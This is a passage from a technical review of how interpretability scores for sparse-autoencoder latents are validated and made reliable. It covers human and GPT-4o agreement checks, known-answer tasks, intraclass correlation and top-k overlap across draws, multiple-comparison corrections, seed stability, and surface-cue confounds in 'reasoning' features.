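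When Smith and colleagues compared several types of real dictionaries, the plain averages showed no clear pattern, but with weighting, nearly all types scored lower when more latents were active at once. Latents that fired more often also tended to have lower interpretability scores. Smith and colleagues are unsure whether frequent latents are a defect, since some may represent something meaningful that nobody has yet interpreted.

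The proposal concerns averages, and ranking single latents the same way would be a mistake. Purity multiplied by the share of texts on which a latent fires equals the number of hits divided by the number of texts, so false alarms don't affect the score. The products for A, B and C are 0.002, 0.018 and 0.020, so C ranks first despite its 1,800 false alarms.

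## Checking the score against human judgement and known answers

A formula can produce a plausible ranking even if the units at the top aren't interpretable, so researchers need an independent check. Human judgement is the strongest, because an interpretable unit is one that people can understand. The next strongest is data with known answers, which shows whether a score finds the right unit, but only for concepts researchers listed in advance. Agreement with another score is the weakest check, since both scores may be wrong in the same way.

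### Predicting which image activates a unit

Early human checks used image networks. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) drew on an experiment that showed people the nine images that activate a unit most and the nine that activate it least. Participants then chose which of two new images also activates the unit strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. The experiment covered 767 units and cost at least $12,000, or about $16 per unit. At that rate, testing a dictionary of 131,072 latents would cost about $2 million.

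Klindt and colleagues replaced the person with a measure of image similarity, which they used to choose the new image closest to any of the nine top images. These choices matched people's with an AUROC of up to 0.71, but only in the early layers of ResNet50. They therefore confined their later analysis to an early layer, in a version of ResNet50 trained on a different set of images. They ranked units by the average similarity among each unit's top five images, which isn't the quantity they had compared with human choices, so the result supports the similarity measure in early layers more than the ranking.

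Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, tested a ranking directly. Their **Machine Interpretability Score** simulates the same task with a better similarity measure:

1. For each of the two new images, take its average similarity to the unit's top images and subtract its average similarity to the least activating ones.
2. Subtract the result for the wrong image from the result for the right one.
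3. Rescale this difference by a constant α and convert it into a probability of choosing correctly.
4. Average the probability over 20 such pairs of images.

The printed formula multiplies the difference by α = 0.16. Since the similarities are cosines, this could never give a probability above 0.66, but Zimmermann and colleagues report scores of 0.99. They probably divided by α instead, which would give 0.99 for a difference of about 0.74.

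Across the 767 units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82, because roughly 30 people judged each unit, which makes the measured accuracy noisy. For a unit that people get right 80% of the time, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only one number, α, to the human data, using 5% of the units, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the correlation.

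They then used the score to choose untested units, taking the 42 highest-scoring and the 42 lowest-scoring in each of two networks, and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen ones and worst on the low-scoring ones. The correlation was 0.85 this time, but leaving out the middle of the range tends to raise a correlation.

This second experiment is a good template for checking any ranking, because it tests the units that the score selects. It also shows that the score can separate good units from bad ones but can hardly rank the best ones, since the top 42 units averaged 0.99 in both networks.

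The human task measures how predictable a unit is, which isn't the same as purity. For example, one Inception v1 neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts. If its top images show both, a person choosing between a new image of a car and an unrelated image will correctly choose the car, so the neuron could score well despite having two meanings. The new images also come from the extremes of the unit's activation range, so the task doesn't show what activates the unit weakly.

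### GPT-4o and people on 100 features

Researchers who study language models more often ask people to check the judge. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced RouteSAE, an autoencoder that selects which layer to read for each token, in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o and human annotators the same instructions and activating texts for 100 of its features. Both categorized each feature and scored its interpretability from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and the annotators put nearly the same share of features in each category, and most of their scores differed by less than two points.

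Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, repeated this check for their own multi-layer autoencoder and gave exact figures. GPT-4o and the annotators gave identical scores to 91 of 100 features, scores one point apart to seven, and scores two points apart to two. Their categories were distributed as follows:

| What the feature responds to | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One word or word family | 31% | 33% |
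| A meaning shared by different words | 42% | 38% |
| A role in the context, such as contrast | 8% | 6% |
| Punctuation, function words or noise | 19% | 23% |

The similar shares are weak evidence of agreement, because people and GPT-4o may have put different features in each category. Given these percentages, they could have agreed on anywhere from 0 to 94 of the 100 features. If GPT-4o had assigned its categories at random in these proportions, it would have agreed with people on about 31.

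The scores are better evidence because Zeng and colleagues compared them feature by feature. But much of the agreement could come from most features getting high scores. GPT-4o gave ScopeSAE's features an average of 4.44. If people and GPT-4o each gave 60% of features a 5, 25% a 4 and 15% a 3, the average would be about the same, and they would agree on 44.5% of features by chance. With those scores, a judge that always answered 4 would never be more than one point off.

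*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so it is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With the invented distribution above, 91% agreement gives a kappa of 0.84, which is still high. Zeng and colleagues don't report kappa or the full distribution of scores, so the real value could be lower. Paulo and Belrose's correlation of 0.84 between people and a language model on the intruder test is easier to interpret, because a judge can't get a high correlation by always giving the same answer.

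A sample of 100 is large enough to rule out an unreliable judge, since the 95% confidence interval for 91 matches out of 100 runs from about 84% to 95%. The sample is too small, however, to rule out rare, serious errors. Although no score was off by three points or more, the true rate of such errors could still be 3%, which would be about 160 of the 5,319 features that passed the initial filter in ScopeSAE's dictionary.

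Those errors matter more in a ranking than in an average. Overrated features are more likely to appear among the 50 highest-scoring features out of 5,319 than in a random sample. A random sample of 100 would include only about one of those 50, so anyone who plans to use the top of a ranking should have people check features from the top, as Zimmermann and colleagues did.

People and GPT-4o also judged the same strongly activating texts. If a feature has a second meaning that appears only in its weaker activations, both will miss it and agree that the feature is clear. Their agreement shows that GPT-4o judges the examples much as people do, but the examples may not represent everything the feature responds to.

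Checking the judge does not make scores comparable between papers. Shi and colleagues reported averages above 4.4 for RouteSAE and between about 3.7 and just over 4.0 for TopK, a standard autoencoder. Zeng and colleagues tested both methods on the same language model, also with GPT-4o as the judge, and got 4.25 and 4.15 respectively. The gap between the methods was at least about 0.4 points in the first paper and 0.1 in the second. The two groups used different scoring instructions and separate samples of features, and either difference could have contributed to the discrepancy.

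### Tasks and games with known answers

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used *indirect object identification*, a task in which a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. The researchers generate the sentences, so they know all three attributes and can calculate exactly how well a latent detects each one.

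To test whether the model represents the sentence in terms of these attributes, Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from the labels, with directions for the values of each attribute. The dictionary approximated the model's activations well and let them control the model's behaviour on the task, so the attributes are a reasonable answer key, although not necessarily the only one.

Sparse autoencoders also found interpretable latents for the task, but these gave less control than the dictionary built from labels. Makelov and colleagues observed two problems that affect rankings. Sometimes the latents captured an attribute with slightly larger activations but missed another that the model also used. If no latent represents an attribute, no score can find one. In other cases, the autoencoder split a simple two-valued attribute across many latents. Each latent may then be pure but have low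 coverage, so a ranking that leaves out coverage can put a latent that captures only a small part of the attribute first.

Board games provide many more known answers. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, studied language models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. A program can replay each game and check, for example, whether there is a knight on f3. For each such property, they used F1 to measure how well the best latent detects it. They also tried to reconstruct the whole board from latents whose precision was at least 0.95.

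Researchers could use the same data to test a score that doesn't use labels, such as one from a language-model judge. They would rank the latents by that score and check whether the top ones have higher F1 for some property of the board. But a low F1 doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless. A latent for "the queen is under attack" could have a clear meaning and still score badly if the list of properties contained only the positions of pieces.

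Artificial features allow even more control, because the researcher decides what activates them. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) created 80 features that respond strongly to some texts, moderately to others and not at all to the rest. For each feature, they wrote a correct description and one that swapped the strong and moderate cases. They compared several scoring rules, including their own Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), in which a language model uses the description to rank three texts by activation. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. A rule based on predicting activation levels did so for 67, and rules based on yes-or-no judgements did so for at most 22.

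The yes-or-no rules were unlikely to distinguish the two descriptions, because both name the same activating texts and differ only in how strongly they say the feature responds. The experiment shows that DAME detects errors about strength. It doesn't test whether DAME can distinguish a feature with one meaning from a feature with two, because Zhang and Wang varied only the order of the strengths.

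### Agreement with another score

Human studies are expensive and known answers exist for few concepts, so researchers often compare a new score with an established one. Gulko and colleagues compared CE-Bench with the interpretability scores in SAEBench, and chose CE-Bench's penalty on sparsity to make the two agree as closely as possible. They then cited this agreement as evidence that CE-Bench works.

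Tuning CE-Bench to match SAEBench still makes sense, because Gulko and colleagues wanted a cheaper substitute that needs no language-model judge, and a substitute should give similar results to the original. They could have avoided the circularity by choosing the penalty on some dictionaries and measuring agreement on others. Even then, high agreement would show only that CE-Bench can stand in for SAEBench, and it would reproduce any errors in SAEBench's scores, such as rating a certain kind of dictionary too highly.

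Zimmermann and colleagues also tuned their score, but to match human answers. They used a small share of the units for tuning and tested the score's predictions on new units with new participants.

### Are the most active latents less interpretable?

Zhang and Wang argue that a dictionary should consist of *atomic interpretable units*, meaning that each latent represents one concept and each concept has one latent. They criticize standard scores for averaging over all latents equally, even though some account for much more of the activation than others. They call a latent's average share of the total activation its *dominance*. In the dictionaries they studied, which had 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation. An average could therefore look good even if the most dominant latents were hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues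 address a similar problem by proposing to weight latents by how often they fire.

To test this, Zhang and Wang sorted each dictionary's latents into four groups by dominance and sampled 20 from each group. The language model Mistral-7B wrote a description of up to 15 words for each latent. In each of 20 questions, it then used the description to rank three new texts by how strongly they activate the latent. The score is the share of questions in which all three texts are in the correct order. Random guessing would score one in six on average.

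Across more than 600 dictionaries, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%, a difference of less than half a question out of 20. The dominant latents scored lower in 65.2% of dictionaries. The difference was largest in BatchTopK and TopK dictionaries, where it exceeded five points. In two other types, the dominant latents scored slightly higher.

The difference remained when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions or compared latents that fire about equally often. On six dictionaries, they also varied which language models wrote and judged the descriptions. The dominant latents scored lower on average every time, by 3 to 19 points. The direction of the difference therefore seems fairly robust, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

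Zhang and Wang also applied a standard yes-or-no test to the same latents in two dictionaries. DAME gave gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points, and the standard test gave almost none. They chose both dictionaries because DAME showed a gap there, so these two cases can't establish how often the tests disagree. The results may also differ because the two tests measure different things. A latent might respond only to Arabic text but respond more strongly to some passages than others, for reasons that no short description captures. It would pass the standard test and do badly on DAME, even though it has only one meaning. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that DAME doesn't determine how many concepts a latent represents.

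They therefore looked for the same pattern in artificial activations generated from 128 known concepts. This removes the language-model judge, so it tests whether dominant latents can be less pure, not whether DAME scores any particular latent correctly. The results depend on the measure:

| Measure | Dominant quarter | Other latents |
|---|---|---|
| Purity, corrected for how common the concept is | 0.082–0.094 | 0.104–0.108 |
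| Correlation with the best-matching concept | 0.447 | 0.273 |

Corrected purity is (purity − π)/(1 − π), where π is the share of examples with the concept. It is 0 for a latent unrelated to the concept and 1 for a pure one. The ranges cover dictionaries of six sizes, and the dominant latents had lower average purity at every size. But purity was very low for all latents. If a concept appears in 5% of examples, a corrected purity of 0.10 means an ordinary purity of about 0.15. These dictionaries mostly failed to isolate the known concepts, so they may be a poor model for real dictionaries whose latents seem much purer. Purity may have been low partly because the measure counts every activation above zero, however weak.

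Dominant latents correlate more strongly with single concepts than other latents do. Zhang and Wang fairly reply that correlation doesn't measure monosemanticity, because a latent that responds to only part of a concept has a low correlation even if it never fires on anything else. Such a latent is pure but has low coverage. In 71 of 105 dictionaries, dominant latents also had a significantly smaller gap between their best and second-best concepts, which is consistent with the idea that they mix concepts. Still, the best single detector of a concept in these data is probably a dominant latent.

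The evidence from larger models is mixed. Dominant latents scored lower in 75% of the dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three sizes of Qwen3. Chance would give about 50%. The Qwen3 dictionaries use BatchTopK, the type that had the largest gap in smaller models. No people judged any of the latents, so the most useful next step would be to have people judge dominant latents using examples from their whole activation range.

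The argument about redundancy depends less on DAME. Even an accurate score for single latents can't show that two of them represent the same thing. Zhang and Wang call two latents redundant if their directions in the model's activations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, dominant latents had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. Latents with more similar directions also tended to have more similar descriptions, although the correlation was only 0.42.

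Some of these pairs fire on different texts. In one dictionary, one latent fires on "they" and another on "he" and "she", and their directions have a similarity of 0.76. Zhang and Wang call this *feature sharding*, where several latents divide up one concept. Whether the two pronoun latents are redundant depends on how finely the researcher divides concepts. They are two pieces of one concept if the concept is third-person pronouns, but two different concepts if the researcher distinguishes singular from plural.

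It is also unclear how common such cases are. Zhang and Wang had GPT-5.6 Sol examine pairs of latents that have similar directions but fire on largely separate texts. The model consistently identified the two latents as parts of one broader concept in 15.8% of pairs, and lacked enough evidence to judge 51.4%. In a smaller matched comparison, the rate was 13.3% for pairs with similar directions and 3.3% for pairs with dissimilar ones. A researcher can check for such cases with little effort by comparing the directions of the top-ranked latents and reading the activating texts of any similar pair side by side.

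## Checking that the ranking repeats

Comparing a score with human judgement and known answers shows whether it measures the right thing. A researcher who plans to study the top ten units also needs to know whether the same ten would rank highest with different sample texts, a different language model or a newly trained autoencoder.

### How a stable average can hide an unstable ranking

Suppose three units score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in one run and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the next. The average is 0.6 both times, but the ranking has reversed.

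The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between units:

ICC = variance between units / (variance between units + variance within units).

The variance within units is how much one unit's score changes from run to run. The ICC is 1 if every unit gets the same score each time, and about 0 if the units differ no more than expected from run-to-run noise. Estimates can be negative, and the ICC for the three units above is −1. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor, values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate, and higher values are good.

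The ICC covers all units, including those nobody would pick, while **top-k overlap** covers only the top of the list. Top-k overlap is the number of units in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one of them. For two random lists from a pool of N units, it is about k/(2N − k). Dividing the observed overlap by this value gives the *lift*, which is 1 at chance. With k = 10 and a pool of 250, the lift is 2.6 for two lists that share one unit, 16 for lists that share five, and 49 for identical lists.

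### Changing the texts, the explainer and the wording

To see how well language-model scores repeat, van der Ben and colleagues took sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. A language model, the explainer, described each feature from up to ten activating texts. A judge, always Gemini Flash, then used the description to compute four scores: detection, fuzzing, purity as FADE defines it, and simulation, the older test in which the judge predicts how strongly a feature activates. They changed one part of this procedure at a time:

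- **Corpus:** the Pile, C4 (also general web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Draw:** five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original description or one of three rewordings.

Here are the results for purity and detection, with Pythia before Apertus in each cell:

| What changed | Purity, ICC | Purity, top-10 lift | Detection, ICC | Detection, top-10 lift |
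|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.122; 0.110 | 3.9; 4.6 | 0.151; 0.414 | 4.3; 9.2 |
| Draw | −0.010; −0.078 | 1.7; 2.2 | 0.178; 0.071 | 2.1; 1.0 |
| Explainer | 0.480; 0.289 | 20.8; 3.8 | 0.747; 0.846 | 2.6; 6.1 |
| Paraphrase | 0.650; 0.849 | 42.9; 30.2 | 0.824; 0.926 | 42.9; 43.8 |

Rewording the descriptions hardly changed the ranking by purity. On Pythia, about nine of the top ten features stayed the same. With a different explainer, six of the ten stayed on Pythia and two on Apertus. With a new draw, the two top-ten lists had only about one feature in common, and a feature's purity in one draw barely predicted its purity in the next. One Pythia feature got practically the same description in all five draws, "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its purity ranged from 0.30 to 0.79, so comparing the descriptions would not have revealed the problem.

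Average purity wasn't stable across draws either. On Pythia it ranged from 0.30 to 0.62, although averages over more than 200 features should differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 if the draws were independent for each feature. The five averages also fell in the same order on Apertus as on Pythia. So something that affects all features seems to have differed between draws, perhaps because one random seed picked texts at the same ranks for every feature. A shift that affects all features equally lowers the ICC without changing the ranking. Judging from the published means and standard deviations, though, removing the shift would raise the ICC for purity only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.01 on Apertus, so the shift isn't the main problem.

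Detection is a better example of a stable average with an unstable ranking. Its average on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across draws, while its ICC was only 0.18. Even a fairly high ICC doesn't guarantee a stable top ten. When the explainer changed, detection had an ICC of 0.75 on Pythia, but the two top tens shared only one feature. Ties are a likely cause. With ten activating texts and ten others, the score moves in steps of 0.05, about the standard deviation between features, so many features tie near the top.

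Fuzzing had the highest ICC of the four scores across draws (0.35 and 0.16), but it was also the only one that changed a lot when the descriptions were reworded (0.24 and 0.27). Rewording the texts is a different test, because it can change whether the latent fires at all. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies this problem in TopK autoencoders, where a latent barely among the k most active can drop out when the text is paraphrased.

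Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much the corpus, draw of texts, explainer, paraphrase and type of autoencoder each contributed to the variation in scores. For purity, the draw accounted for 62% on Apertus and 67% on Pythia (63% in their detailed table). The five percentages add up to about 100, so they seem to leave out differences between the features themselves. The type of autoencoder accounted for 1% or less. If two papers report different average purity for their autoencoders, the choice of texts could easily be the reason.

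These results come from one layer in each of two models and a single scoring model, so another scoring model might be more or less consistent. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only the scores' reliability, not whether they measure interpretability. Reliability alone doesn't show this, because ranking latents by their index number would also repeat perfectly.

### When different corpora should give different rankings

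Rankings from two corpora can disagree even when the scoring method is sound, because the corpora contain different text. A feature that responds to code comments may look pure on GitHub but have nothing clear to respond to on Wikipedia, so its rank should change. Of the 258 Pythia features that fired on the Pile sample, only 215 fired on the Wikipedia sample.

Ten texts are too few to estimate a polysemantic feature's purity well. One draw may contain ten similar texts and another a mixture, even though the feature's purity on the corpus is the same. Specialisation can't explain this disagreement, because neither the feature nor the corpus changes between draws.

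The Pile and C4 are a useful intermediate case because both are general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues report that the top ten features by simulation on these two corpora overlapped less than chance, with a lift of 0.68 on both models, and attribute this to noise in the sampling of texts. Their detailed table instead gives 0.68 as the average over all six pairs of corpora on Pythia, and 0.97 on Apertus. "Less than chance" is also too strong. Over six pairs, a lift of 0.68 means about two shared features in total, where chance would give about three, and the confidence interval runs from 0 to 2.63. The overlap is what random lists would produce, which is still a poor result for the ranking.

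For purity, the lists were more similar across corpora than across draws from the same corpus. This may be because the corpus experiment used each feature's ten strongest texts, while the draws came from the top 100, which include weaker and probably more varied activations. Always using the ten strongest texts may make a score more repeatable, but it does so by leaving out most of what the feature responds to.

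### Selection by luck

Requiring a minimum number of activating texts excludes latents that look pure only because they rarely fire. But latents that fire often can also look pure by chance if the target and background sets are small. Suppose that 16,384 useless latents each fire on any given text with probability 1/2. Each has a (1/2)¹⁰ chance of firing on all of five target texts and none of five background texts, so we expect 16 of them to separate the two sets perfectly. With ten texts in each set, the expected number is 0.016.

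Larger sets make perfect separation by luck very unlikely, but the luckiest of these useless latents can still look good. With 50 texts of each kind, it would fire about 40 percentage points more often on target texts than on background texts. With 1,000 of each, the difference would be about 9 points.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known example, a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon seemed to show brain activity until the researchers corrected for the number of places they had tested. For a ranking of latents, a simple check is to shuffle the labels, rank all the latents again and record the best score, repeating this 100 times. If the top latent's score with the real labels doesn't clearly beat those 100 scores, luck alone could explain it.

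*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a more formal method. It gives each latent a *knockoff*, an artificial copy that imitates how the latents vary together but has no connection of its own to the labels. A classifier receives the latents and their knockoffs together, and each latent's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A latent with no connection of its own to the labels should score below zero as often as above it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance. On 4,096 film-review sentences, Enkhbayar kept 129 of 512 latents as related to sentiment, at a threshold meant to limit false discoveries to 10% on average.

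That limit holds only if the knockoffs are good imitations. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-curve model, which poorly fits activations that are mostly zero. The paper also describes the other 75% of latents as noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow, because the method can miss weak detectors and latents that duplicate one another. The 512 candidates were the latents with the highest average activation out of 32,768, so the test would have excluded an excellent detector that rarely activates.

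### Separate data for selection and scoring

As with firing thresholds, the simplest remedy is to select latents on one part of the data and score them on another. Of the 16 latents that separated the first texts by chance, on average only 0.016 would also separate five new target texts from five new background texts.

Real detectors will usually score lower on the new data as well, because a top score is usually partly luck, so the second score is the one to report. Detection across draws on Pythia has an ICC of 0.18, which means that a unit scoring two standard deviations above average in one draw will, on average, score only 0.36 standard deviations above it in the next. But testing on new texts from the same dataset can't expose a surface cue that runs through the whole dataset.

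### Repeated draws and the Stability Check

Averaging over several draws makes a score more reliable. If one draw has a given ICC, the reliability of an average over m draws is

m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC).

For detection on Pythia, 14 draws would be enough to reach 0.75. Purity on Pythia would need about 22, even after removing the shift common to all features. Purity on Apertus would need about 300, so rating many more texts per draw makes more sense there. Five draws on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours, which is a good reason to repeat the scoring only for a shortlist.

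Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check before interpreting such scores. The researcher runs the evaluation several times, changing only one factor (by default, the draw), and computes the ICC and the top-k lift. They recommend caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2.

The cut-off for lift is too easy to pass. Two top tens that share one unit have a lift of 2.6 in a pool of 250 units, and a lift of 172 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents. Purity on Apertus passes this part of the check with a lift of 2.2 across draws, despite its negative ICC. Requiring a minimum number of shared units, such as five out of ten, would be more useful.

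Their **Minimum Reporting Checklist** asks each paper to state:

- the name, size and domain of the corpus;
- the number of activating texts and how the researchers selected them;
- the number of independent draws, acknowledging a single draw as a limitation;
- the name and version of the explainer;
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the top-k lift.

The scoring model also belongs on the list, and its omission is surprising because van der Ben and colleagues themselves note that it can influence the scores.

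### Intervals on ranks

Sampling error alone can change the order of two units, but a ranked list makes every difference in position look real. Suppose two units have true purities of 0.60 and 0.55. If each estimate comes from 300 activating texts, the less pure unit will rank higher about 11% of the time. With 30 texts each, this will happen about a third of the time.

A researcher can show how uncertain the ranks are by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the texts, with replacement, and recomputing every unit's score and rank. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of a unit's ranks form its interval. A unit with an interval from 1 to 4 is a much safer choice than one with an interval from 1 to 300, even if the second unit ranks higher in the original list. Reporting how often each unit makes the top ten is also useful.

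The texts resampled to check the ranking should come from the part of the data kept for scoring. If a unit ranked highly because of a few lucky texts in the selection data, resampling that data will keep drawing those texts and make the unit's rank look more secure than it is.

### Comparing autoencoders trained from different seeds

All of these checks keep the dictionary fixed, but the latents a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the random weights it starts training from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity.

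Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared if both directions give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others.

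Latents tend to match less often across seeds in larger dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched 91.8% of latents in dictionaries of 512 and 54.5% in dictionaries of 32,768, although the larger dictionaries also had twice as many active latents per input. The percentage also depends on the matching rule, so results from different papers are hard to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore reports both a loose count, in which several latents may match the same one, and a strict count like Paulo and Belrose's.

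A ranking needs a measure of how stable each latent is across training runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other 95 runs. They counted a latent as reappearing if the cosine similarity between decoder directions was at least 0.7. In a TopK dictionary of 16,384 latents, 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced that 10% only to about 8%.

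The type of autoencoder made a large difference to stability. With the standard penalty on activation size, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, but the autoencoder explained 83% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 89% for a less stable TopK autoencoder with about the same number of active latents.

Unstable latents more often respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and they matter less to the model's predictions. Removing them worsened predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely those fire. Stability is therefore a reasonable way to choose between two latents with similar scores.

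Interpretability scores can't replace this check. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent that fires on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description had a detection score of 0.865, but the latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on something else. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some of the latents still got high detection scores, but few of them reappeared across seeds.

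A latent that doesn't reappear may still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although unstable latents rarely recurred individually, as a group they covered much the same set of directions in every run. Two autoencoders may divide the same information differently, much as one map may divide a region into north and south and another into east and west.

A researcher with a second autoencoder should therefore repeat the whole ranking on it and compare the texts on which the two top-ranked latents fire, as well as looking for a copy of the first latent. If the two fire on mostly the same texts, the result doesn't depend on the seed, even if their directions differ. If the second dictionary needs three latents to cover those texts, it still captures the information, but the single latent was partly a product of one training run. Few people can train 96 autoencoders, but even three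 extra runs are informative, because a latent that reappears in half of all runs would appear in all three only one time in eight.

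## Testing whether a top feature follows the behaviour or the dataset

A ranking can stay the same across new samples and new autoencoders and still put the wrong unit first. If nearly every text that shows a behaviour also contains a certain word, a unit that detects the word will score well on every sample from that dataset. To find out whether a unit follows the behaviour or a surface cue like this word, a researcher needs texts that contain the cue without the behaviour and texts that show the behaviour without the cue.

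### How a contrast set rewards surface cues

Suppose a researcher wants a unit that detects backtracking, where a model drops one approach to a problem and tries another. The target set has 1,000 texts with backtracking and the background set has 1,000 ordinary texts. The word "wait" appears in 95% of the target texts and 2% of the background texts. One unit fires exactly when "wait" is present, and another responds imperfectly to backtracking itself.

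| | Cue detector | Behaviour detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on target texts | 95% | 80% |
| Fires on background texts | 2% | 5% |
| Purity | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Purity × specificity | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The cue detector wins on every measure. Adding coverage to the score doesn't help, because the cue detector has better coverage too.

Now suppose the researcher collects new texts in which "wait" appears in half of those with backtracking and half of those without. The cue detector's purity and specificity both fall to 0.5, so their product falls to 0.25. The behaviour detector still scores 0.89 if its firing doesn't depend on the word.

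The original 2,000 texts already contain some evidence of the difference, since 50 show backtracking without "wait" and 20 contain "wait" without backtracking. The cue detector is wrong on all 70, while the behaviour detector fires on about 40 of the 50 and only one of the 20. Reading such exceptions is an easy first check, but there are too few of them to affect the ranking.

The choice of background text can also change which feature ranks first. If "wait" appeared in 6% of the background texts instead of 2%, the cue detector would score 0.88 and rank second.

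### Inserting tokens into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues tested whether real "reasoning" latents are cue detectors. In each configuration they took the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d between reasoning and general web text. They studied 22 configurations. Fourteen combine seven model layers with two reasoning datasets, six use other models, and two repeat one configuration with a different ranking measure. A latent had to meet three criteria to count as a genuine reasoning feature:

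1. It fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text.
2. It doesn't fire on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
3. It keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

A high Cohen's d is evidence only for the first criterion. ReasonScore is even more prone to failing the second because it starts from a list of typical reasoning words.

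To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues used *token injection*:

1. Find the tokens, pairs and triples of tokens on which the latent is most active in the reasoning texts.
2. Insert a few of them into 64-token pieces of web text in eight different ways, such as placing three tokens at the start or replacing random words.
3. Compare the latent's activation on 500 texts with insertions and 500 without, and keep the largest Cohen's d of the eight.

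These are the results for all 1,400 candidates in the 14 main configurations:

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

The insertions had at least a small effect on 45% to 90% of candidates, depending on the configuration. Including the additional models and ranking measures widens the range to 43% to 96%. Ranking by AUROC or frequency ratio didn't avoid the problem. In the configuration where ranking by Cohen's d gave 90%, the other two measures gave 95% and 96%.

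However, a small effect is weak evidence that a latent is a cue detector. With a d of 0.2, a random text with insertions has a higher activation than a random text without them only about 56% of the time. If we count only large effects, 23% to 66% of candidates qualify in the main configurations, and only 3 of 200 qualify in the small model Gemma-2-2B. Keeping the best of eight results makes the test broader but adds little noise, because with 500 texts in each group, fewer than 1% of unaffected latents would reach a d of 0.2 by chance.

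For one configuration, Ma and colleagues also report activation strength. Mean activation was 417 on web text, 550 after token insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so insertion closed 94% of the gap. But a few very active latents dominate these means. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure insertion closed only about a third of the gap. This configuration had the fewest token-sensitive candidates of the 14 main ones, so the gap may close further in the others.

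### Counterexamples written by a language model

A latent that passes the injection test could still respond to a longer phrase or a style of writing. Ma and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, try to break the remaining latents, with at most 20 from each configuration. The model saw the latent's strongest tokens and examples and proposed what the latent detects. It then wrote two kinds of text:

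- **False positives** contain no reasoning but fit the proposed pattern. One counts if it activates the latent at more than half of the highest level seen on the reasoning texts.
- **False negatives** paraphrase the reasoning that activated the latent most. One counts if the activation stays below 5% of that highest level.

Gemini wrote five of each per round for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three successes of each kind. It then made the final classification.

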